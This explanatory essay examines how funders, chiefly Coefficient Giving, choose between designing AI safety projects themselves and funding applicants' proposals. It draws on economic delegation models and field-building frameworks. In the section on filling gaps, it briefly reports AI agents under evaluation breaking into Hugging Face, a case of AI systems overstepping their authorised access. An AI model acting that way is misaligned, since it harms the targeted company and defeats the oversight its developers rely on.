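# Active and responsive grantmaking in building a new research field

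## What active and responsive grantmaking are

In active grantmaking, the funder decides what should exist, then finds people to do it or sets up an organization that will. In responsive grantmaking, which many funders call passive, the funder chooses among the proposals and renewals that others bring. Foundations and government agencies practise both, often in the same office. The difference matters most to a funder that wants a new research field to grow, because few people in such a field are in a position to send a proposal, and the funder may know, or believe it knows, what the field needs before anyone asks for money. It is hard to tell when an expert funder's design will do better than what applicants would have thought of themselves.

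### Grants, fields and the largest AI safety funder

A grant is money that a funder gives to a person or organisation for some purpose, without asking for repayment or a share of ownership. "Grantmaker" can mean the institution that gives the money or the employee who investigates requests and recommends whether to fund them. A field is a line of work with enough people, institutions, shared knowledge and standards to sustain itself, and field-building means paying for those things.

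AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways nobody can stop. It includes technical research on the systems, security at the companies that build them, and the policy and law that govern both.

Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up to direct their giving, and their foundation, Good Ventures, still supplies most of the money. The name change accompanied an expansion to more donors. The organisation now offers free advice to anyone who wants to give away a large sum, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that donors other than Good Ventures had provided over $200 million in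 2025.

Berger's letter also describes a small case of field-building. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to some students connected with Stanford who had the idea for a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme, which became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

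A restricted grant pays for a stated project. An unrestricted grant, or general operating support, pays for anything within the grantee's mission, so the funder has to judge the whole organisation rather than one plan. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for unrestricted grants and expected the grantee's plans to stay close to its past successes. It advised organisations that wanted to try something new to apply for a project grant instead.

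### One gap, six ways to fill it

Grantmaking ranges from purely responsive to purely active, depending on how much of the project the funder supplies. The most responsive funders supply only the money and the decision on whether to fund. As funders become more active, they also supply the topic, then the plan of work, then the choice of leader, and finally the idea. Six common modes, from most responsive to most active, are renewals, open applications, requests for proposals (RFPs), directed programmes, institutions launched around a chosen leader, and founders recruited for the funder's idea.

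Suppose a funder wants a system for routinely reporting and studying AI incidents. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside researchers joined an independent investigation of what the agents had done.

The least a funder can do is renew a grant. For example, a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public record that holds over 5,000 reports collected over eight years, according to Trustible (2026), a software company that sponsors the collaborative. A funder that had paid for part of this work would review what its money bought, ask users whether they rely on the reports, and decide the size and length of the next grant. The collaborative would still decide what counts as an incident. Trustible promised to have no say in that as a condition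 of its own sponsorship. A renewal can also increase a grantee's support. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes encouraging existing grantees to propose bigger plans. One of them, Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, was recommended for $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

With an open application, the funder posts a form on its website and waits for proposals. A researcher in hospital safety might propose collecting reports of errors by diagnostic software. The grantmaker would weigh that proposal against the other applications, which might include nothing else about incidents. If nobody applies to work on the subject, it goes unfunded, and the funder may never notice the gap.

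In an RFP, the funder names the topic publicly. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals gave "an AI incident tracking database" as an example of what it would fund, and it listed incident reporting protocols among the company practices it wanted people to develop. An applicant first spent about an hour on an expression of interest. If the funder liked it, the applicant spent two to six hours on a full proposal, then talked with a grant investigator, and the two could change the plan and settle the budget.

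The terms of the call also limited which projects it was likely to fund. Coefficient Giving usually preferred a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. A database fits those terms, but a new body with the staff to investigate serious incidents at any AI company probably does not, however good the proposal. Late in 2025, while the call was open, the funder's staff still counted better incident tracking among the field's unfilled gaps. In January 2026 the funder closed the call and moved staff towards finding and filling gaps themselves.

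In a directed programme, the funder also writes the plan of work. It appoints a programme manager, an expert on a temporary contract who designs the programme, picks its teams and can stop their work. In a programme on incident reporting, the manager might conclude that companies will not report incidents until they can do so without exposing trade secrets. The manager would then contract one team to write a common report format and another to build software that removes confidential details, before a trial with a few willing companies. If the companies were willing to share reports without the software, the manager could end that contract. Teams still compete, but only for parts of the manager's plan, so a team with a different theory of why companies don't report could not apply to test it.

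A funder can also start from a person. It might approach a retired head of air accident investigation, offer her five years of funding, and let her decide whether to build a database, an inspectorate or a research centre. Two recent grants by Coefficient Giving also centre on one person. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Coefficient Giving does not say who first proposed either grant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders pitched the funder or the funder invited them.

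In the most active form of grantmaking, the funder starts with an idea and then looks for someone to carry it out. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, defines active grantmaking as scoping a project or organisation that would fill a critical gap, headhunting a suitable founder, and persuading that founder to take the money and build it. His *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes the last step as helping the founder start quickly and ambitiously. It lists a credible scorecard of AI companies among dozens of projects that still need a founder. Muehlhauser adds that this method takes far more staff time per dollar than other kinds of grantmaking.

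For AI incidents, the funder's staff would write a short description of, for example, an independent body that takes confidential reports from AI companies and investigates the serious ones. They would then list people who could run it and start calling them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, points out that aviation has incident investigators and that AI had nothing similar until recently.

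### Where the two modes run together

When a funder recruits a founder to carry out its idea, Muehlhauser expects the project to change to suit the founder's strengths and strategic views. For example, the person who agrees to run the incident body may think that investigations will fail without legal powers, and want to begin with voluntary reports from hospitals. The funder must then decide whether it still wants to pay for a plan that is partly the founder's.

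Responsive grants can also combine the funder's ideas with the applicant's. Julian Hazell, who made grants on Muehlhauser's team, says grantmakers do more than accept or reject incoming proposals. An investigator can reshape a proposal while evaluating it, by asking for a budget that enlarges one strand of work and shrinks another, suggesting a hire the applicant had not considered, or tying the second half of the money to milestones. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, until then a research group, launch a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered a fellowship, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

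The source of this story is friendly to Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's author. But the guide also warns that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion that the grantmaker does not feel strongly about, and may mistake a passing thought for a condition of funding. A funder can therefore be more active than it means to be. It may later treat a set of proposals as evidence of what the field wanted to do, when some of them reflect applicants' guesses about what the funder wanted to hear.

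Grantmakers draw the line between the modes in different places. Muehlhauser groups proposals that arrive through a request for proposals (RFP) with others that "come our way", and separates both from grantees that the funder creates. 80,000 Hours lists writing RFPs among the ways grantmakers look for projects instead of waiting for them. Both are reasonable, since in an RFP the funder chooses the topic and the applicant proposes the project. A funder's claim that most of its work is active therefore means little unless we know whether it counts RFPs as active.

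### How much money AI safety has

According to 80,000 Hours, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

That last jump was not certain. In March 2026 Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because enlarging existing grantees and creating new ones compete for the same staff. He said he would put longer-term growth first if he had to choose.

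Published totals differ a good deal, even for one funder in one year. Here are four for Coefficient Giving in 2025:

| Amount | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $157 million | Grants by the technical AI safety team | Coefficient Giving |
| $351 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| Over $400 million | AI safety, on a figure the funder shared privately | 80,000 Hours |
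| Over $1 billion | All causes, including global health and farm animal welfare | Coefficient Giving |

The bottom row is the easiest to misuse, because "over $1 billion" is also the forecast for AI safety alone in 2026. Grants for AI policy, which the label on the $351 million does not mention, may account for the gap between the second and third rows, but Coefficient Giving has not said so. A year's commitments can also be much larger than what grantees receive that year, because one commitment can cover several years of spending, as Epoch AI's three-year grant does.

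Totals for the whole field also depend on who counts as a recipient. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz put $30 million into OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 through their foundation. That is more than three times the $9 million that donors supposedly gave to all AI safety work that year, so the smaller figure must leave out most or all of the OpenAI grant. Whether to include it depends on whether one considers OpenAI to have been a safety organisation. Counts of philanthropy also miss public money. In September 2026 LawZero, the safety non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic funding of AI safety up to the middle of 2026 came to under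 $5 billion, based largely on Coefficient Giving's disclosures.

The larger sums from the autumn of 2026 are promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Those gifts may go to any cause, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The shares could also lose value before then. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and other established donors also depends on AI.

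## Deciding who should choose the projects

A funder that designs its own projects assumes that it knows better than applicants what the field needs. People debated similar assumptions long before AI safety existed, first over whether governments should plan economies and then over whether they should plan science.

### The case for leaving the choice to researchers

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances rather than science, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. No central office can collect this knowledge, because it changes daily and statistics leave out the details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot". In grantmaking, that person is the researcher who knows which colleague is about to leave a job, which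 laboratory would share its data, and whether she would spend ten years on a problem.

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, which supports letting funders choose projects, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. He also thought that the man on the spot needs to know what is going on elsewhere, and that he learns this from prices. Grants have no prices, and an applicant rarely knows what other people have proposed or why a funder turned them down, whereas a large funder knows both.

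Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, thought that published results coordinate scientists' work much as prices coordinate a market. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one person fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If a single authority told everyone where to put each piece, the group would work no better than that one person. Polanyi thought that grants should go to the scientists and subjects that scientists themselves judged most promising. If grants were awarded this way, he thought, it would not matter how many funders there were or whether the money was public.

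Polanyi's main evidence was a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed state money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it so vague and trivial that he refused to support it. After a year the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, but the recommendations had almost no effect. Nobody at Manchester told Polanyi, its professor of physical chemistry, that his committee had called for a strong school of analytic chemistry.

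Polanyi concluded that no central authority could improve on the way new lines of research arise by themselves. One episode is too little evidence for that conclusion. By his own account, the Society drew up lists and sent a letter, which is a weak test of what a funder can do with money and staff to recruit people. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

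Polanyi's alternative is also hard to apply to a new field. He praised Manchester for always giving its chair of physics to the most able candidate, whatever their speciality, and he thought a subject deserved more money once a growing number of distinguished scientists worked in it. A field with hardly any distinguished scientists would have to wait for funding. Polanyi also warned that research stagnates and unsound reputations grow in countries without an established scientific opinion, and a young field may have the same problem.

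Michael Polanyi thought it impossible to steer science towards public benefit, because nobody can foresee its uses. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. A funder of AI safety has the different goal of preventing a particular harm, so it cannot judge projects by scientific merit alone, and it may have reasons to pay for work that scientists find dull.

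### The case for a funder's own judgement

Holden Karnofsky argued for trusting the funder in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He called the approach hits-based giving. He suspected that a few "hits", or grants with enormous effects, account for most of the good philanthropy does. A million dollars with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths prevents as many deaths, on average, as a million dollars that is certain to prevent 500. He was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

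Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops for poor countries, which people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that we hear less about the failures, but argued that few philanthropists were prominent enough to have made the list, so the successes did not come from a huge number of attempts.

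If hits matter most, a funder should not wait for experts to agree, because ideas they agree on probably have funding already. It also should not settle for a compromise among many decision-makers, which tends to be defensible but seldom extraordinary. Karnofsky wanted staff to study a field deeply and get to know its best-informed people. The person who knew most about a cause would then largely determine the strategy and the grants.

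Only part of this is an argument for active grantmaking. Karnofsky also advised funders to back strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than paying "unremarkable people/organizations to carry out plans that appeal to us". He wanted decisions to move towards whoever had the deepest understanding, which was often the grantee. His essay supports funders trusting their own judgement about people much more than it supports them writing a plan and then looking for somebody to follow it.

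Karnofsky acknowledged the dangers of personal ties. He shared a house with people who had similar interests, and his staff were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants. He said they disclosed these ties to decision-makers and looked for opposing views, but he would not exclude friends' ideas because that might mean missing the best grants.

The organisation has since become somewhat more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a page that updates the essay, says staff estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. The organisation asks for clear goals and strong track records. One of the successes listed on the page is a 2017 grant to David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize for protein design. Baker was already a leader in the field and already wanted to use machine learning,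 so the funder contributed by recognising that he was right when other funders would not give him sustained support.

### When the better-informed person should decide

Economists who study firms have worked out when a boss should let a subordinate decide, and much of their reasoning also applies to funders and applicants.

In a simplified model, every possible project is a point on a line, and one point is best for the funder's goals. The funder's loss is the square of the distance between that point and the project that goes ahead, so a large miss is much worse than a small one. If the funder decides alone, it misses by the size of its error about what the field needs. An applicant may know exactly what the field needs but choose a different project because her goals differ from the funder's. She may want more publications, for instance.

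If the funder's error is 3 and its goals differ from the applicant's by 2, the funder loses 9 by deciding and 4 by delegating, so it should delegate. If its error is only 1, it loses 1 by deciding and 4 by delegating, so it should decide. If the applicant also makes errors, typically of 2 in either direction, a funder that delegates loses 4 from the difference in goals and another 4 from the applicant's errors. The total of 8 is barely better than the 9 that a funder with an error of 3 loses by deciding.

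Could the funder ask the applicant for advice and then decide for itself? Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing over the decision is usually better, unless the conflict of goals is large compared with the funder's uncertainty. (Dessein wrote about a "principal" and an "agent", the economists' terms for the boss and the subordinate.)

Another made-up case shows why. Suppose a scale from 0 to 12 measures how much of a project should be basic research. The funder knows only that the right answer is somewhere on the scale, with every point equally likely. The applicant knows the answer but always wants 2 points more research than the funder would. There are then three things the funder can do:

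| What the funder does | What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | It picks the middle of the scale, 6 | 12 |
| Asks for advice, then decides | It picks 1 or 7, depending on the advice | 7 |
| Lets the applicant decide | She picks 2 points too high every time | 4 |

Advice helps so little because the applicant has a reason to exaggerate, so the funder has a reason to discount what she says. She can credibly say only whether the answer is above or below 2. The funder picks 1 if she says "below" and 7 if she says "above". The cutoff is 2 because, when that is the answer, she would like a 4, which is equally far from both picks. Delegating stays the best choice until the gap between their goals reaches about 3.5. Beyond that, the funder should ignore her and pick 6.

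Most responsive funders take a middle course, letting applicants design the project but keeping the right to reject it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of goals is extreme. But this result depends on the boss having many options to choose from. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject*, studied a decision with only two options and found that an uninformed boss does equally well by taking advice or by delegating. Either way, some weak projects get through, since an adviser can recommend them in the same terms as strong ones. So a funder may gain little from the applicant's freedom once it is deciding whether to accept a finished proposal. Most of the gain comes earlier, when applicants choose which project to propose.

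Funders can also rule out some projects and let researchers choose among the rest. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested this approach in a laboratory. A worker knew which of three projects was best, while the manager knew only how likely it was that the worker's interests conflicted with her own. In theory, the manager should allow all three projects if the chance of conflict is below 30%. Between 30% and about 48%, she should rule out the project that a worker with conflicting interests would choose at her expense, and above that she should allow only one. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But many kept the decision and relied on the worker's advice, which worked better than standard theory predicts because workers mostly lied only when interests conflicted.

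A request for proposals resembles this kind of limited delegation. Experiments that compared open with specified topics are better evidence about grants than a laboratory game.

So far, the applicant has known from the start which project is good. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a boss and a subordinate who must both work to find a good project. The subordinate makes less effort if the boss may overrule her, because her work is more likely to be wasted. Delegating the decision gives her more reason to search, but she may choose a project that suits her better than the boss.

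Suppose that the best project is worth 100 to a funder and the applicant's favourite is worth 80. The applicant finds her favourite 80% of the time if she has the final decision, but only 40% of the time if the funder can overrule her. The funder, working separately, finds the best project half the time. If the funder keeps the decision, it gets 66 on average, because half the time it gets 100 and otherwise it relies on an applicant who has usually found nothing. If it delegates, it gets 74, assuming the applicant takes the funder's project when she has found none herself. If the funder instead finds the best project 90% of the time, keeping the decision is worth at least 90, even if the applicant stops trying, while delegating is worth 82.

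Aghion and Tirole therefore expect bosses to keep the decisions they know very well from experience, and to delegate more when a change is new than when it imitates something that has worked elsewhere. They call the evidence for the second prediction weak. That prediction would support letting applicants choose the projects in a new field, where a funder has few earlier examples to copy.

Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" distinguishes the right to decide from actual control. A boss with too many decisions to make will approve proposals that she has no time to examine, and control passes to the people who write them. A funder can have a detailed strategy on paper while overworked staff approve whatever arrives. Subordinates may also tell a boss less when she can overrule them and their goals differ from hers. In grantmaking, a researcher with a good idea might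 keep it from a funder that could give it to another founder.

One of their compromises suits grants well. The boss lets the subordinate begin without permission and can stop the project later, but stopping it causes some loss. So she stops it only when it is going badly enough to justify that loss.

### How good the best proposal is likely to be

A funder can compare its own idea with the best of the proposals it receives. The quality of the proposal it picks depends on how many it receives and how well it can judge them.

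As another illustration, suppose that the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the funder's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, where 0 would mean the ratings were useless and 1 that they were perfect. The top-rated of three proposals will, on average, have a rating about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, a standard deviation being a measure of how much proposals typically vary. Because the correlation is 0.5, the proposal's expected true quality is half that far above the mean, or 0.42 standard deviations. The top-rated of 100 proposals has an average rating 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected quality is 1.25 standard deviations above.

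| Proposals received | Expected quality of the top-rated one, if the correlation is 0.5 | The same, if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.01 |

The funder's own project must be worth more than the figure in the table. The number of proposals matters a lot. A funder with perfect judgement would get only 0.85 from three proposals, less than a funder with mediocre judgement gets from 100.

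The funder should also discount its rating of its own idea. Suppose staff rate their project 2 standard deviations above the average proposal, and their ratings of their own ideas are as unreliable as their ratings of other people's. We should then expect the project to be about 1 standard deviation above average, which is better than we would expect from the top-rated of ten proposals but worse than from the top-rated of 100. Staff may be even less reliable when rating their own ideas, because nobody else has had a chance to reject them.

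A small pool of proposals is partly the funder's doing. Open Philanthropy found that the opportunities available to it depended heavily on the interest it showed in a cause, including its willingness to pay. A funder can therefore advertise before building something itself. But a wider call may bring weaker proposals. If a call raises the number of proposals from three to 30 but lowers their average quality by half a standard deviation, the best proposal improves only from 0.42 to 0.52. If average quality falls by a full standard deviation, the funder ends up worse off.

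### What the two calculations leave out

Both calculations leave out what happens after a project is chosen. Somebody has to run it for years, and people may work harder on their own ideas. A founder who takes on a funder's idea may know less about why it might fail. The calculations also leave out the extra staff time that active grantmaking takes.

The delegation model assumes there is an applicant to delegate to. The pool calculation assumes all proposals compete on one scale, so it doesn't help a funder who receives 100 proposals on one problem and none on another. It also uses a bell curve, in which no proposal is hundreds of times better than the rest. If Karnofsky is right about hits, a large pool could be worth much more than the table suggests, provided the funder can recognise an exceptional proposal.

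Neither calculation includes the value of what the funder learns. A funder that accepts some proposals it would not have thought of may find out that it was wrong about what the field needs, and it will have fewer chances to find this out if it funds only projects it designed itself.

### Are strong proposals scarce in AI safety?

Muehlhauser wrote in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving and other funders did not receive promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to see. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use. If nobody applies, the table gives no figure for the funder's own project to exceed, and the project only needs to be a better use of money and staff time than the funder's other options.

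Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants for the same funder, reported something similar before his team opened its public call for applications. When the staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent grants were ready to fund. But he agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back over the previous year or two. Some good projects may never have reached anyone with time to look at them.

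Both men work for the same funder and were describing what it considers promising. Muehlhauser was also advertising for a recruiter to help find founders. Their remarks are good evidence that the funder saw gaps it could not fill from the applications it received, but weaker evidence that few capable people wanted to do the work.

Funders of advocacy on US policy described the opposite problem, with more good proposals than money. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group published its rejection letters from funders. Coefficient Giving had told the group that several organisations were doing great work and there were not enough donors to fund them all. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. Rejection letters tend to be polite, so we should not rely on them too heavily, but Coefficient Giving gave a specific reason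 why money was scarce, which was that groups that lobby receive less favourable tax treatment. A funder deciding whether to design its own project therefore needs to count the proposals for that particular kind of work, since a shortage of proposals in computer security is little evidence of a shortage in lobbying.

### How expert are the grantmakers?

The head of the rejected group also questioned whether the funders were experts. In mid-2025 he went through the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions, including Coefficient Giving and Longview. He found that only a few had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism, the movement that most AI safety funding grew out of, and that none had made grants outside it. He concluded that they had learned their methods from one another, and urged funders to hire experienced grantmakers and publish scoring rules. He had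 a personal stake, since his group had closed for lack of money.

His count also left out people who made grants only for other causes. One of Longview's staff had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation, and the critic suggested that the AI team ask this colleague for help.

Some grantmakers defended their methods. One wrongly told the critic that no functioning fund had formal criteria. The critic had spent five years helping to run funding rounds for homelessness services, and these rounds had published points for results such as the number of flats provided. Another grantmaker had once wanted to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers had to rely on judgement. A third worried that advocates would chase any target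 they were given, for example by holding pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the scores when they had a good reason. A reader who commented on the exchange thought the problem had more to do with temperament, because the funders preferred political neutrality while the most valuable work was becoming political.

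The dispute mixes up two kinds of expertise. Experience at another foundation might teach someone to compare proposals fairly, and so raise the correlation between ratings and quality, but it would not teach them which safety research is missing. That requires knowledge of AI, which the critic did not count. He did count political experience, finding about four people with a background in academic-style research for every political advocate. This imbalance is a more serious problem for a funder that wants to design its own projects. The same staff could have an error of 1 about what research the field needs and an error of 3 about how to pass a law. In that case, they should design research projects themselves and let advocates plan their own campaigns.

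Grantmakers may also learn less from experience in this field than in others. The critic pointed out that a funder of malaria work can check infection rates afterwards, while nobody can observe how much a paper on AI governance reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's grant investigators forecast each grant's odds of success and later check the forecasts, but only against outcomes that staff can observe, such as whether a grantee hired its team or published its results. Still, if the funder published separate records for projects it designed and projects applicants proposed, outsiders could judge its expertise much better than they can from its employees' career histories.

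## Finding what a new field lacks

The applications a funder receives are a poor guide to what a field lacks, because they cover only the projects that somebody thought of and was willing to run. To find the missing projects, the funder has to study the field itself. Some foundations now use a checklist for this, and historians have described how several earlier funders did it without one.

### A checklist for diagnosing a field

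In the 2000s the James Irvine Foundation, which makes grants in California, wanted more high schools to combine college preparation with career training. After about three years of grants, it concluded that this approach, then called "multiple pathways", would neither spread nor last without a strong field behind it. It asked the Bridgespan Group, a non-profit consultancy, to work out how to assess a field. *The Strong Field Framework* (James Irvine Foundation, 2009) sets out the method, which other funders can follow, and defines a field as a community that works towards a common goal using common approaches.

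Bridgespan divided a field into five parts, and revised the list in 2020 after another decade of advising funders:

| Part of a field (2009) | Signs of strength | Place in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | People agree on a purpose and think of themselves as members | Part of "actors" |
| Standards of practice | Written methods, model programmes, respected training | No heading of its own |
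| Knowledge base | Evidence that the methods work, and researchers who study and share it | Kept |
| Leadership and grassroots support | Influential leaders and broad public backing | Part of "actors" |
| Funding and supporting policy | Organised sources of money and helpful laws | Money is under "resources"; policy is part of the field's surroundings |

A funder starts by defining the field's goal, its methods, the people in it and the sceptics outside it. The guide recommends drawing the boundary as narrowly as possible. "Foster care" would be too broad, because people in it disagree too much about goals and methods. Next, the funder interviews people from across the field. Ten to 15 interviews are enough if it only wants to choose its own grants, but if it wants the field to adopt a shared plan, it should hold 25 to 50 and set up an advisory committee. It asks everyone about the same five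 parts of the field, then turns the weaknesses into a short list of recommendations, some for the next year or so and some for the next decade.

Bridgespan interviewed more than 60 people about multiple pathways, including a few prominent sceptics. The interviewees agreed on the goal, but few saw multiple pathways as their main field, and they used its key terms differently. California had too few teachers trained in the approach. Randomised studies had found benefits for students in individual career academies, but nobody had shown that a whole school district could achieve the same results. Bridgespan recommended a precise definition, even if it alienated some people in the field, along with district-wide trials and a campaign for state money. A school could have applied for a grant to train its own teachers, but it had little reason to propose a definition that might exclude other schools.

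Bridgespan's revision, *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020), added two parts to the list. A "field-level agenda" is a strategy that members develop together, and "infrastructure" means the organisations that connect them, for example by running conferences. It also argued that a field's needs change as it grows. In an emerging field, a funder should pay for research, new leaders and a wide range of solutions. Once the field is forming, the funder should help its leaders agree on an agenda, pay for infrastructure and recruit other funders. A mature field mostly needs chances to reconsider its plans as circumstances change.

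One example is the American campaign for same-sex marriage. Voters in 13 states passed bans in 2004, and some organisations wondered whether to give up. In 2005 two foundations brought together 26 leaders of gay and transgender rights organisations, with the understanding that foundations would pay for a strategy if the movement agreed on one. The leaders produced a plan to win marriage rights nationwide within 15 to 25 years, and funders put $153 million into the effort. The funders had found that the field lacked a common plan, but they let the field's leaders write it.

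### Can the checklist predict which fields will grow?

The evidence behind these frameworks is thin. Bridgespan drew the 2009 version from earlier frameworks and kept refining it during the multiple pathways study, so that study could not test it. The 2020 version rests on published research, more than 30 interviews and a review of 36 fields, ranging from polio eradication to bail reform. Many of those fields had not solved their problem, which makes the sample better than one containing only successes. But Bridgespan already knew how the fields had turned out when it rated them. It found that successful fields have more money, more varied members and better infrastructure, but they might have acquired these because they were succeeding.

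The history of teenage pregnancy in the United States shows how hard it is to tell whether a new field caused the changes that followed. Farnham and colleagues say that the field began forming in 1996, when a national campaign with a numerical target started. But by their own figures, the pregnancy rate peaked in 1990 and fell by 63% by 2013, and they acknowledge that changing social norms and the economy may have contributed.

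They also found investments that should have worked but produced no significant results. They explain this by saying those fields were not yet ready. That may be true, but nobody can check it unless the funder measures readiness before making the grant. Otherwise, any failure can be explained this way.

In *Building a Field*, Cao Yu, Henderson-Frakes and Corral Peña (2016) wrote that relatively few comprehensive evaluations of field-building existed, and reported one themselves. In 2009 the Blue Shield of California Foundation, the largest investor in California's domestic violence field, spent a year studying that field. The foundation had been paying the running costs of more than 100 agencies. It found that daily crises and competition for money had given the agencies' leaders a "fortress mentality", which kept them from working together. The foundation then spent $15.2 million on leadership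 training, stronger organisations and networks. Among the last group of trainees, the share with a state-level leadership role rose from 20% to 63%.

The evaluators compared trainees with their own earlier answers, so we don't know how many would have risen without the training. One author worked for the foundation and another for the firm it hired as evaluator. Still, the foundation's diagnosis is a good example of something a funder can see better than applicants can, since agencies competing for the same grants were unlikely to propose a project to make them cooperate.

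A more recent evaluation found mixed results. The Heising-Simons Foundation made 194 grants worth about $107 million between 2011 and 2023 to build a field of early mathematics teaching. Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*, report that articles on the subject in prominent journals rose from 50 in the five years ending in 2012 to 304 between 2018 and 2022. Researchers in a network funded by the foundation counted the articles. National fourth-grade mathematics scores were flat or falling, with a sharp drop after the COVID-19 pandemic.

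Nothmann and colleagues treat the growth in research as groundwork for better scores later, and point out that one foundation can hardly expect to raise a whole country's scores. But evaluators would see the same pattern even if the research never helped any children. Nobody had assessed the field in 2011, so they also had to ask people to remember what it was like a decade earlier.

None of these studies rated a large number of young fields and checked ten years later which had grown, so they don't show whether the checklist predicts growth. Until a study does this, a funder can use the checklist to avoid overlooking things, but has no grounds for expecting a field to succeed just because it has all the parts.

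### AI safety measured against the checklist

In AI safety, a funder has trouble even defining the field. Alignment researchers, computer security specialists and lobbyists may share a goal, but they have few methods in common, so the 2009 guide would probably treat them as separate fields.

The largest funder has let people in the field disagree. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to fund when their organisation entered the field in 2015. Its staff did not know, for example, whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. It therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and let grantees pursue their own approaches. Many grantees disagreed about what the risks were. It later funded a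 group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, and another that found the models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Such disagreement may be a good sign in a research field, because nobody yet knows who is right, though Bridgespan might count it as weak shared identity.

The field has begun to develop standards. Researchers at Stanford, with a grant from the same funder, built a test of hacking ability called Cybench, which evaluators now run on new models before release. Several AI companies have also adopted if-then policies, which commit them to particular safeguards if a model becomes capable of particular kinds of harm. But tests like Cybench measure how dangerous a model could be, not whether any safeguard would work.

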